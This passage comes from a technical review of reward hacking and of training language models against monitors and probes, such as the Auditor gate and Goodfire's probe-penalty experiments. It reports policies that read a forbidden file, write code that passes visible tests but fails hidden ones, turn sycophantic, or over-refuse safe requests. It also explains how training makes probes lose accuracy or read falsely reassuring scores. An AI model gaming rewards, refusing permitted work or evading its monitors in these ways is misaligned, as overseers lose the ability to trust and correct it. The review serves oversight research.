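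The exploitative examples are harder to get. They come from a second language model, the Hacker, which reinforcement learning trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Some of its high-scoring responses are simply good, so the team needs a way to pick out the exploits. For each prompt it compares the Hacker's response with the preferred and rejected answers in the data. Write R for reward and h for the hidden state:

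G = max(0, R(Hacker) − R(preferred)) / |R(preferred) − R(rejected)|

C = cosine of the angle between h(preferred) − h(rejected) and h(Hacker) − h(rejected)

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred answer, or zero if it doesn't. C is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred answer does. Responses with a high S become examples of exploitation. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's response 4, so that G = 2. If C = 0.2, then S = 1.6, and the response looks like an exploit. If C = 0.9, then S = 0.2, because the response seems to have more of the qualities people liked in the preferred answer. If the Hacker's response scores only 1.8, G and S are both zero.

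The two networks train against each other. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus half of log A, so its reward is highest for high-scoring responses that the Auditor classifies as genuine. The Auditor then trains on the Hacker's latest outputs. After a warm-up period, the Auditor updates only while the Hacker is succeeding on average, which stops it from getting too far ahead. A store of up to 1,000 exploits that the Auditor missed earlier keeps it from forgetting how to detect old exploits.

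To test the result, the team gathered 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with a reward above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's scores averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave average scores of 0.78 for the genuine responses and 0.34 for the exploits.

Across the three tasks, the Auditor's average AUROC was 0.82. Beigi and colleagues also report false positive and false negative rates of 4 to 9% among high-reward responses. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 in every task, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same test set. The 0.82 average is probably the better guide to how the Auditor performs on a broad mix of responses.

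The training data may also contain a confound. The genuine examples are answers from a dataset and the exploits are written by the Hacker, so a classifier could do well just by telling the two sources apart. If the Auditor did only that, it would mark down everything a policy writes, good or bad. The policies it helped to train stayed about as helpful as those trained without it, which suggests that it learned more than the difference in source.

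### Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's confidence

Once the contest is over, the team freezes the Auditor and trains a fresh policy on a gated reward:

gated reward = R · A^γ.

This γ is different from the one in InfoRM's penalty, and is set to 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for programming. With γ = 2 and the average scores above, the gated reward is 0.91 × 0.89² = 0.72 for a genuine response and 0.89 × 0.21² = 0.04 for an exploit. The raw rewards were almost equal, but after gating the genuine response's reward is about 18 times as large. With γ = 3, the rewards are 0.64 and 0.008, a ratio of about 78. The formula only makes sense for positive rewards. With γ = 2, a response with a reward of −2 and A = 0.21 would get −0.09, so looking like an exploit would raise its reward.

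At γ = 3, an exploit with exactly A = 0.21 keeps 0.9% of its reward, but the programming exploits kept 7.3% on average. Most of them must have kept almost nothing, while a few, which training then reinforces, kept nearly everything. This fits an error rate of about 5%.

Even so, gating worked better than any of the alternatives the team tried. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) | Programs passing held-out tests (%) |
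|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| InfoRM as the reward | 43.7 | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
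| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Gating cut code gaming from 57% to 18%, and more programs passed the held-out tests. Sycophancy fell almost to its starting level with little loss of helpfulness. The pattern was the same for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But code gaming was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

The table also includes an outside evaluation of InfoRM, in which the policy still gamed the tests in 36% of cases with InfoRM as the reward. InfoRM's own evaluation used GPT-4 to look for three other kinds of failure, so a policy could show none of those failures and still cheat at programming.

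The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative, because both methods learn from the Hacker's outputs. Gating led to 14 percentage points less code gaming than retraining did. The gate is probably just a better reward function, perhaps because a separate nonlinear network can express distinctions that the retrained model missed. Beigi and colleagues instead explain that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor acts continuously during training. This can't fully explain the difference, because the Auditor is frozen too, so R · A^γ is as fixed a function of the text as a retrained reward model is.

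An Auditor also mainly detects the kind of hack it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy detects padding with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, and vice versa, but between programming and either of those tasks the AUROC is only 0.55 to 0.62, close to guessing. Hacking itself transfers more easily between programming and the other tasks. A Hacker trained only on programming raised sycophancy from 36% to 59%.

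Even a poor Auditor seems to reduce hacking. Gating rewards with an Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61% to 48%, although its AUROC for programming was only 0.58. This is possibly because a gate shrinks all rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger and keeps the policy closer to its starting point. An ordinary KL penalty also lowered code gaming to 48% in the Llama-2-7B experiments. A fall in hacking is therefore weak evidence that a gate can recognize hacks.

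### Frozen parts and circular labels

In both methods the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. If developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons, its hidden states change, and they must refit the Auditor or InfoRM's reference distribution. Freezing helps because the policy can then change the score only through its text, as with a probe on a frozen copy. Fel and colleagues found that the balanced accuracy of a probe on the policy itself fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients flowed through the probe's score.

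A frozen Auditor is still subject to the selection effect from the normal model, in which training on R + M favored outputs that M overrated. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand ordinary training because it was already exposed to a Hacker trained to fool it. This is plausible if the Hacker found most of the exploits that the later policy might find. But they don't report the Auditor's AUROC on the outputs of the policy it helped to train. About 18% of that policy's programs still gamed the tests, and it matters whether the Auditor gave those programs a low or high A. Monitors used as penalties can also miss degenerate outputs, as happened when the policy collapsed in a few of the 670 training runs by Wong and colleagues.

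The labels raise a separate worry, because S comes from the reward model's own scores and hidden states. A detector trained on them could end up repeating what the reward model already encodes. The team tested this in several ways, with these average AUROCs:

| How the team chose the exploitative examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Randomly | 0.58 |
| By direction only (C) | 0.70 |
| All of the Hacker's outputs | 0.74 |
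| By excess reward only (G) | 0.78 |
| By a separate measure for each task | 0.80 |
| By the full score S | 0.82 |

Most of the benefit comes from excess reward, and examples verified by a separate measure work about as well as those chosen by S. The team also built a test set in which genuine responses had low C and verified exploits had high C. On this set, the Auditor's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.79, while that of the classifier using only the direction fell from 0.64 to 0.43. So the Auditor doesn't just reproduce the rule used to choose its examples.

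These checks can't rule out errors in the preference data. Suppose the people who compared answers consistently preferred a confident tone, whether or not the answer was right. Preferred and rejected answers then differ in confidence, and a Hacker that writes with still more confidence gets a high reward with C close to 1. S is near zero, so the Hacker's responses never become examples of exploitation. The genuine examples are confident too, unless the separate measure happens to catch the wrong ones. InfoRM has the same problem because tone predicts the labels, so the bottleneck keeps it. A confident wrong answer then counts as an outlier only if it is more extreme than what the starting policy wrote.

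For errors like this, the correlation c between the reward's mistakes and the monitor's is close to 1, and reading a deeper layer doesn't lower it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that follow the preference direction or come from faulty preference data. Training with InfoRM did produce much shorter answers than training with an ordinary reward model, so a bottleneck can weaken a bias that only partly predicts the labels, but training doesn't push it to remove a bias that predicts them well.

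### Related detectors and later tests

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the reward model's hidden layers. These networks split activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper finds a distinct pattern of features when a reward model's preference is unstable, and it leaves monitoring that pattern during policy training to future work. *IR³* (2026) compares a policy before and after training, reconstructs a reward that would explain the change, and looks for signs of hacking in it. This could help an auditor who has no access to the original reward model.

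*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines how small an error in the head could reverse a training update. In many recent methods, an update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for its group and less likely if it is below. Let a be the difference between the response's reward and that average, and d the distance between its hidden state and the group's average hidden state. The head's weights would have to move by at least |a|/d before a changed sign. If a = 0.5, that minimum is 0.25 when d = 2 but only 0.05 when d = 10. As with the Mahalanobis distance, an unusual hidden state is a reason to trust the reward less. But this method compares the hidden state with those of other current responses, so the reference point moves with the policy.

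*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups InfoRM's original index, the Auditor and CausalRM together. CausalRM splits the reward model's hidden representation into a part that should reflect real preferences and a part for confounders such as wordiness, and uses adversarial training to keep the two separate.

The CausalRM paper, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), also includes the closest thing to a retest of InfoRM under sustained training. It used InfoRM, with the recommended settings, as the reward for mathematics problems. As training went on, the policy wrote more solutions that broke off early or lacked a final answer in the required format, and its measured accuracy collapsed. Some of that collapse may reflect missing answers more than worse reasoning, but the reward still failed because it let the policy stop giving answers.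 The experiment tested InfoRM only as a reward, so it doesn't show whether the outlier measure would have risen before accuracy fell.

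## Probes on the policy: training through the gradient, the reward or a frozen copy

A probe on the policy reads a network that changes during training, whereas a classifier on a reward model can read one that stays frozen. How quickly the probe goes out of date depends largely on how its score enters training.

### Two ways to lower a penalty

Fel and colleagues derive two terms in the gradient of a probe penalty. One makes outputs with high penalties rarer, and the other lowers the score of an unchanged output by moving the activations that the probe reads.

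A toy policy with two adjustable numbers, a and s, shows how the terms compete. The policy cheats with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−a), and the probe gives a cheating answer a score of s. Honest answers score 0, so the average penalty is p · s. The penalty's slope is s · p(1 − p) with respect to a, and p with respect to s.

When a = 0 and s = 1, the policy cheats half the time, and the slopes are 0.25 for a and 0.5 for s. One downhill step of size 1 gives a = −0.25 and s = 0.5. The penalty drops from 0.50 to 0.22, but the cheating rate only drops from 50% to 44%. If the policy cheats 90% of the time, the slopes are 0.09 and 0.9, and nearly all the movement goes into the score. In a real network the same weights affect both quantities and the ratio could be quite different, but nothing in the penalty favors better behavior over a lower reading.

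Detaching the score removes the direct pull on the activations, and reading a frozen copy also removes the side effects of other updates:

| Design | Network the probe reads | What can change the score of a fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flows through the score | Current policy | The penalty itself, and side effects of other updates |
| Score is only a reward | Current policy | Side effects of updates |
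| Score comes from a frozen copy | Starting model | Nothing |

Under the reward-only design, the policy can still find text that the probe scores incorrectly. For example, simpler probes that Wong and colleagues tried in early experiments were easy to evade as responses grew longer during training.

### Reward hacking in a number puzzle

Fel and colleagues tested all three designs at Goodfire, which sells interpretability-based training and so has a commercial interest in showing that developers can train on a model's internals and still monitor it.

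Their reward hacking experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on a version of the Countdown puzzle. The model reads some numbers from a file and must combine them to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, but the prompt forbids opening it. A correct solution on attempt n earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, so a correct first attempt earns 1 and a correct second attempt earns 0.9. The model can reach the maximum reward by opening the forbidden file or by learning that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

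The team fitted a probe on the starting model's layer 19 activations at the tokens that open permitted and forbidden tool calls. For a second version, the team used a difference of means, subtracting the average activation on honest examples from the average on examples of cheating. The team computed this direction from made-up software tasks rather than the puzzle.

During training, each attempt's score is the highest score among its tokens. The team standardizes this score among the 32 attempts at the same problem and subtracts it from the reward, with a weight of up to 0.4. An attempt two standard deviations above its group's average loses up to 0.8 of reward. The weight shrinks when the rewards in a group are similar and is zero when they are equal.

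Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Removing peeking attempts from each update worked in only one of three runs. All the probe penalties, including those with gradients through the score, suppressed peeking within about ten updates. Honest solving reached 96 to 98% by the end of training, averaged over three runs of 150 updates each.

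The behavior learned on Countdown carried over to chess puzzles that the policies had never trained on, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The starting model peeked in 30% of episodes and solved 26% honestly. Ordinary training on Countdown raised peeking to 99%, while every policy trained with a probe penalty peeked in at most 0.4% of episodes. The policies trained with a penalty solved 48 to 71% of the puzzles honestly, and training with the frozen reader gave the best result.

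That reader was a separate model, Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the policy and has its own probe direction, so some of its advantage may come from its size.

The designs differed much more in their effect on the original probe. When gradients passed through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted calls) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing. With the other designs it ended at 0.87 to 0.90, still about five times as many errors as before. Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 under every design.

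Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so part of the fall could come from a uniform shift in scores that a new threshold would fix. But the direction of the best probe also changed, and it changed most when gradients flowed through the score.

The puzzle was also a favorable test because an honest strategy earned as much as peeking, so the penalty only had to make peeking slightly less rewarding. When a policy can earn a high reward only by cheating, training pushes it harder to lower the probe's score while still cheating. The penalty also weakened as the policy began to succeed on every attempt at a problem, which reduced the pressure on the probe late in training.

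The probe tests were also limited because the team ran each trained policy on attempts that the starting model had written. This shows whether the policy represents that text differently after training, but not whether the probe would detect a new kind of cheating in the policy's own attempts.

### Training away harmful answers

Fel and colleagues then measured AUROC on harmful requests, using Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified to remove its tendency to refuse. This experiment had no task reward, so the training signal came only from the probe and a KL penalty. Most runs had 50 updates of 32 harmful prompts each, with one run per setting.

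The gradient design, from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, lowers the probe's score through the policy's activations and refits the probe after every update. The other designs use a difference of means between harmful and safe answers as a reward. Each token's penalty is its own harm score plus a discounted sum of the later scores. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 2 and the discount is 0.5, their penalties are 0.5, 1 and 2. Training therefore discourages the words that lead into a harmful passage as well as the passage itself.

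A separate judge model rated harmfulness from 0 to 1. The table shows results on harmful and safe prompts that the team never used to choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, with Mistral before the slash and Llama after it:

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered (%) | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 / 0.72 | 91 / 89 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
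| Gradient through a refitted probe | 0.21 / 0.30 | 91 / 86 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Reward read from the current policy | 0.01 / 0.02 | 72 / 73 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 / 0.03 | 67 / 81 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Preferences from a text judge | 0.38 / 0.52 | 91 / 90 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

The rewards reduced harm the most and barely affected the original probe, but the policies trained on them refused many more safe requests. On Mistral, the policy trained with the frozen copy left a third of the safe prompts unanswered, compared with 9% for the starting model.

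The gradient and reward rows use different kinds of probe, so the table alone can't show that the gradient damaged the probe. For a closer comparison, the team used the same probe in both ways for 50 updates. The original probe's AUROC was 0.58 to 0.64 with gradients through the score and 0.84 to 0.86 with the score as a reward, compared with 0.87 without a harm penalty. Refitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 in the gradient runs.

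The team also started from a penalty computed on the frozen copy and added a gradient through a fixed probe on the policy. This change alone lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Across a wide range of strengths, the original probe ended between 0.52 and 0.74 whenever gradients flowed through the score, and between 0.81 and 0.86 when the reward came from the frozen copy.

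Refitting the probe during training mattered for behavior but didn't save the original probe. With a fixed probe and a gradient through its score, harmfulness got stuck at 0.53 to 0.62 on the prompts used to select models. Refitting brought it down to 0.05 to 0.07 by update 50, but those policies answered only 36 to 52% of safe prompts. (The gradient row in the table comes from gentler settings or earlier updates.)

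### Longer runs

Longer training made the gradient design worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, while refitted probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. The network therefore still contained information about harmfulness, but the original probe no longer read it correctly. An AUROC of 0.30 is below chance, so the probe usually scored harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.70, but a developer would need labeled examples to know to reverse them.

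The same runs had another problem with the penalty. To keep training stable, the team left tokens out of the loss if their activations were more than twice the usual size. Training through the probe made activations larger and eventually pushed tokens past this limit, so a low loss could mean only that the penalty no longer applied to those tokens.

With a frozen copy, the original probe still worked after the longest runs. Its AUROC was 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama, and measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the policies had become much less useful, answering only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. Their answers to harmful requests had grown to the length limit and consisted of moralizing or strings of refusal phrases. Asked for a defamatory article, the Mistral policy replied, "I am not a lawyer and I strongly condemn any illegal activities".

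The frozen copy protected the representations, but the policies still exploited its scores through the text they generated. These runs looked successful when judged only by the original probe and the harmfulness score.

### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison of the three designs. The best independent evidence is about training with gradients through the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, trained the same two kinds of model against harmfulness. When the probe stayed fixed, its loss went to zero while judged harmfulness stayed above 0.40. When the team kept updating the probe on the current policy's activations, harmfulness fell substantially. However, many of the new answers were disrupted text or empty instructions, and at most 1% were explicit refusals.

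The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score on prompts that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs. The score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and the answers stayed coherent.

After this training, new probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the starting models. The paper therefore concludes that monitoring still works. This is consistent with Goodfire's finding that the original probe fails in the same design, because a developer can still monitor the policy by refitting the probe.

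Refitting was also fairly easy in these experiments because each team had labeled text and only needed to run the new policy on it. If a policy had learned an unfamiliar form of misbehavior, refitting would require new examples and someone able to recognize them.

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) used a probe in both ways at once. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems, subtracting the probe's score from the reward and letting gradients flow through the probe. In all three runs, the score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step, yet 95 to 97% of the final programs passed the visible test and failed hidden ones.

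The team had validated the probe at the end of the program, where its AUROC was 0.775. But in training, the software read the probe after an added exchange in which the model states that it answered truthfully. The score there was always near zero, so the policy trained almost as if there were no monitor, a problem that the hidden tests exposed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training through a probe, but it shows that a broken monitor can look reassuring.

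There is less evidence on the other two designs. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used probe scores to decide which of two answers a small model, Gemma-3-1B, should prefer, so no gradient passed through the score. In image generation, *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a safety probe on a policy's outputs after reinforcement learning. The probe's AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.96 before reinforcement learning. Unlike the Goodfire tests on harmfulness, this test used the trained policy's own outputs, but the domain is too different for it to count as a replication.

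### Features as Rewards

Goodfire had used a frozen copy earlier in the year in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims normally takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every output in training. The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of examples with web search, then fitted probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT to predict Gemini's verdicts.

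The pipeline uses four probes:

1. A localization probe finds the spans of text that make a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false. If it is high enough, the policy reviews the claim in a separate context and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A retraction probe estimates whether a retraction properly deals with the error.
4. A correction probe does the same for corrections.

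Only the retraction and correction probes enter the reward, and during training they read a frozen copy of the starting model. The starting model also reads the text and rates its legibility and relevance, and the reward multiplies these ratings by the relevant probe's score. An illegible correction therefore gets little reward even if its probe score is high. Another constraint keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40, so that the policy doesn't just retract everything.

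After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but training explains only part of that reduction. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction and inserted it into the answer while the policy was still writing. Of the 58 points, 35 came from the effect of these insertions on the rest of the answer, 13 from the repaired claims themselves, and only 10 from a decrease in the policy's own tendency to hallucinate.

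Much of the largest component doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to a blog post on the project, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, inserting the untrained model's corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9%.

The 10% improvement seems to be real. The trained policy made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the gain didn't come merely from making fewer claims. Its answers won 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons judged by Gemini, which suggests that their general quality hadn't changed. Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for checking with Gemini and web search.

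To test whether the reward probes still worked after training, the team had them choose among 32 attempts, once using activations from the starting model and once using activations from the trained policy. Gemini then checked the chosen attempts. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, so a developer could run the probes on the trained policy instead of the frozen copy.

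This test is useful because it uses new outputs and an outside check. But it used a single training run, and it measured how good the chosen attempts were, not the probes' AUROC. The system also took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct before the probes ranked anything, which made a difference less likely to appear.

The monitoring probes, which never entered the reward, also partly worked on the trained policy. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% of all false claims. The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, where it received the exact location of each claim. In use it relied on the localization probe to find the claims, so training may not have caused the misses.

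In the transfer test, 360 steps of training didn't disturb the policy's own activations much as a side effect. The test doesn't quite support Goodfire's conclusion that changing behavior was far easier than changing representations, because those activations had no influence on the reward and training therefore had no incentive to change them. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious, and say that further optimization could plausibly change the result.

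### What a frozen copy can't recognize

A probe on a frozen copy always gives the same text the same score, but that score can still be wrong. If the copy produces the same activations for an honest answer and a sham one, no probe on those activations can tell them apart, as is also true of a reward model's hidden layers.

The frozen copy is also limited to what the starting model had learned. If the starting model had wrongly learned that a treaty dated from 1921, the copy contains the same error, and a probe may fail to distinguish a false statement about the treaty from a true one. Labels from a web search help only if the activations contain some trace of the error. A policy that learns new skills can also produce mistakes or shortcuts that the copy never learned to distinguish from good work.

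The legibility and relevance ratings in *Features as Rewards* also came from the starting model, so a weakness in that model could affect every part of the reward at once.

Training then leaves a larger share of errors that the probe on the frozen copy misses. If the probe detects 60 of 100 false claims, and training removes 50 of those 60 but none of the other 40, then 50 false claims remain and the probe detects only 10 of them. Its detection rate has dropped from 60% to 20%, although neither the copy nor the probe has changed. A test on the old text would show no decline, because the frozen copy gives that text the same scores as before. Detecting the decline would require testing the probe on new outputs with independent labels.

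In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) encountered a related limit when they trained a model to write practice problems for other models. The project came from the company Vmax, with one co-author from Goodfire. The team counted a problem as useful if a given solver got it right in one to three of eight attempts. They used a probe on a frozen copy to predict which problems would be useful, instead of running the solver during training.

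When the policy wrote coding puzzles for a small solver, the share of useful puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, as measured by running the solver afterwards, even though the probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.65. But about 74% of the new puzzles were on a single topic, sorting and ordering, up from 32% before training. The probe scores each puzzle separately, so writing nearly the same puzzle many times doesn't lower the score.

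The team also tried using the lower of two probes' scores as the reward. This reduced the dominant topic's share only to 69%, and the share of useful problems fell to 17.3%. Both probes read the same frozen copy, so neither could make a distinction that the copy didn't represent.

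## How a concept stays in the network after a probe has lost it

A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, so it reads a single direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. If its accuracy collapses during training, that direction no longer separates bad cases from good ones. The cases may still be separable along another direction, by a curved boundary, or in a different layer. The concept has left the layer only if no function of its activations can tell the cases apart, which no finite set of tests can prove.

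In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to remove traces of writers' demographic traits from text classifiers. They trained each network against an adversary, a second classifier that tried to recover the trait from the network's hidden representation. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier that they then trained on the same representation did substantially better.

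### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues sort monitors by how much of the original probe the developer replaces:

| Level | Monitor | What it needs | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | Nothing new to run it, but labels to check it | The old direction no longer separates the cases |
| L2 | A refitted linear probe on the same layer | Labeled examples and their current activations | The fit found no direction in this layer that separates them |
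| L3 | A nonlinear probe on the same layer | The same, and usually more examples | This type of reader finds nothing, so the layer may have lost the concept |
| L4 | A probe on another layer | Access to the other layers and a new fit for each | The concept is unreadable in every layer the developer tried |
| L5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Only the text, and a model able to judge it | The text doesn't reveal the behavior, or the other model can't recognize it |

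If L1 fails and L2 succeeds, the developer can repair the monitor by refitting it. If L2 fails and L3 succeeds, the situation is worse, because the concept then appears to be gone under every linear probe on the layer. Success at L5 is useful for catching bad behavior but doesn't show that the concept is readable inside the policy.

A probe gives only a lower bound on what a layer contains, and *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) adds that its accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. Different classifiers can also recover different amounts of information from the same representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its erasure method with several kinds of nonlinear classifier. On one dataset, where always guessing the more common label is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network reached 52.9% and a nearest-neighbor classifier 57.3% on the same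 representation. Testing with only the neural network would have underestimated how much of the concept was left.

### The concept moves to another direction

Suppose a layer has two numbers. Cheating outputs average (1, 0), honest ones average (−1, 0), and each number has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The original probe reads the first number. If training rotates the averages by an angle θ, they move to (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, −sin θ), and the probe's AUROC becomes Φ(√2 · cos θ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

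| Rotation | Original probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 50° | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 120° | 0.24 | 0.92 |

The two groups are as far apart as before, but at 90° the original probe does no better than chance, and at 120° it usually ranks honest outputs above cheating ones.

A uniform shift in the scores is milder, because a new threshold repairs the monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a shift like this after training against a fixed probe. Scores fell for both harmful and harmless answers, so the harmful ones also ended up below the threshold, but the two groups remained separable. When the team kept refitting the probes, the probes instead rotated by up to about 90°. A uniform shift can't be the whole explanation, because it would leave AUROC unchanged, and Fel and colleagues found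 a large fall in AUROC in a similar setting, even with a fixed probe.

Concepts can also drift when nobody penalizes them. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) trained image classifiers on one task after another. Many concepts that seemed lost reappeared once the new activations were mapped linearly to the old ones.

### Why a blocked concept grows back

Fel and colleagues explain the drift with a two-layer linear network. Each input x has some core features, which the model should use, and one unwanted feature u, all with variance 1. An encoder W turns the input into a hidden layer, a projection P deletes chosen directions from that layer, and a head w makes the prediction:

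ŷ = w · P W x.

Before the projection starts, the network has finished its initial training and has a separate hidden direction for u. The projection deletes exactly that direction, and training resumes with P fixed. This is the limit of a very strong penalty, where nothing can pass along the penalized direction.

Let W_u be the direction in which u moves the hidden layer, and δ = ŷ − y the prediction error. For squared loss, training changes W_u at the rate

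−(Pw) · average of (δ · u).

W_u doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a new encoding can grow from zero. If u is independent of the core features, the average of δ · u just after the deletion is −β, where β is the weight that the best linear predictor gives to u. Growth therefore starts at the first step, along Pw, the direction through which the head already reads the core features. The deleted direction receives no gradient, so the old encoding stays unchanged.

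For example, let the target be y = c + u, with one core feature c. The hidden layer is (c, u), the head adds the two numbers, and the projection deletes the second. The prediction becomes c and the error −u. One training step of size 0.1 changes the hidden layer to (c + 0.1u, u). The projection still deletes the second number, but the head now receives c + 0.1u, so the prediction regains a tenth of its dependence on u.

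For the concept to drift, the head must still read something after the deletion, the layers below must still be training with access to u, and the prediction error must still correlate with u. Growth stops when that correlation reaches zero. For reward hacking, the corresponding condition would be that the policy can still get more reward by using the concept, but this extrapolates from a result about supervised learning.

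If the developer finds the new direction and deletes that too, the error correlates with u again and the concept can return. Repeated deletion also does damage. In the example, deleting the direction that now carries u also deletes c.

Stopping training early can help if the core features are a good substitute for u. Suppose some combination of them has a correlation of 0.95 with u. Training first puts weight on both u and the core features, which recovers most of the lost accuracy, and only later shifts the weight back to u. When the weight on the core features peaks, 2% of the extra error remains, and reliance on u is at 53% of its old level. If u were independent of the core features, reliance on u would be at 86% of its old level for the same remaining error.

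The team also saw the drift in an image classifier. Waterbirds is a benchmark of birds on land or water backgrounds. In the team's version, all 2,066 training images show landbirds over land or waterbirds over water, so the bird and the background predict the label equally well. With ordinary training, the image model DINOv2 was right only 51.6% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background.

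The researchers then penalized the classifier for relying on the background direction, which they computed as the difference between average activations on the two backgrounds. When they kept this direction fixed, the classifier shifted to representing the background along a new one. In one set of runs, they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, which was often enough to track the shift, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95%. When they recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back after each update.

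### A direction can turn while the probe still works

In the harmfulness experiments with Mistral, the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50° when the reward came from a frozen copy, but the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84. In the two-number example, the same rotation lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.82.

Fel and colleagues explain this with a distinction from neuroimaging between patterns and filters. The difference of means is a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A linear probe is a filter, which also has to suppress variation that has nothing to do with the concept. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations,

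filter ∝ Σ⁻¹ · pattern,

so the two generally differ unless the activations vary equally in every direction.

The pattern can also turn alone. Suppose the averages again start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the second number has a standard deviation of 5. If training moves the averages to (1, 1.2) and (−1, −1.2), the difference of means turns by 50°. The probe uses only the first number, which hasn't changed, so its AUROC is still 0.92. A refitted probe reaches just 0.93 because the second number is so noisy.

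The direction of the best probe can also turn a lot. In the Countdown experiments, it turned by roughly 58° when gradients flowed through the score, and the original probe's accuracy fell close to chance. It turned by 40 to 50° in the other designs, but there the original probe kept most of its accuracy. The angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe on labeled examples.

### The concept leaves the layer

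Training can reduce some penalties by erasing the concept. Let a be the background coordinate of an activation and g the strength of the classifier's response to it. A penalty on g² pushes the classifier to ignore the background. A penalty on (g · a)² falls to zero if the classifier ignores the background (g = 0) or if the encoder stops representing it (a = 0).

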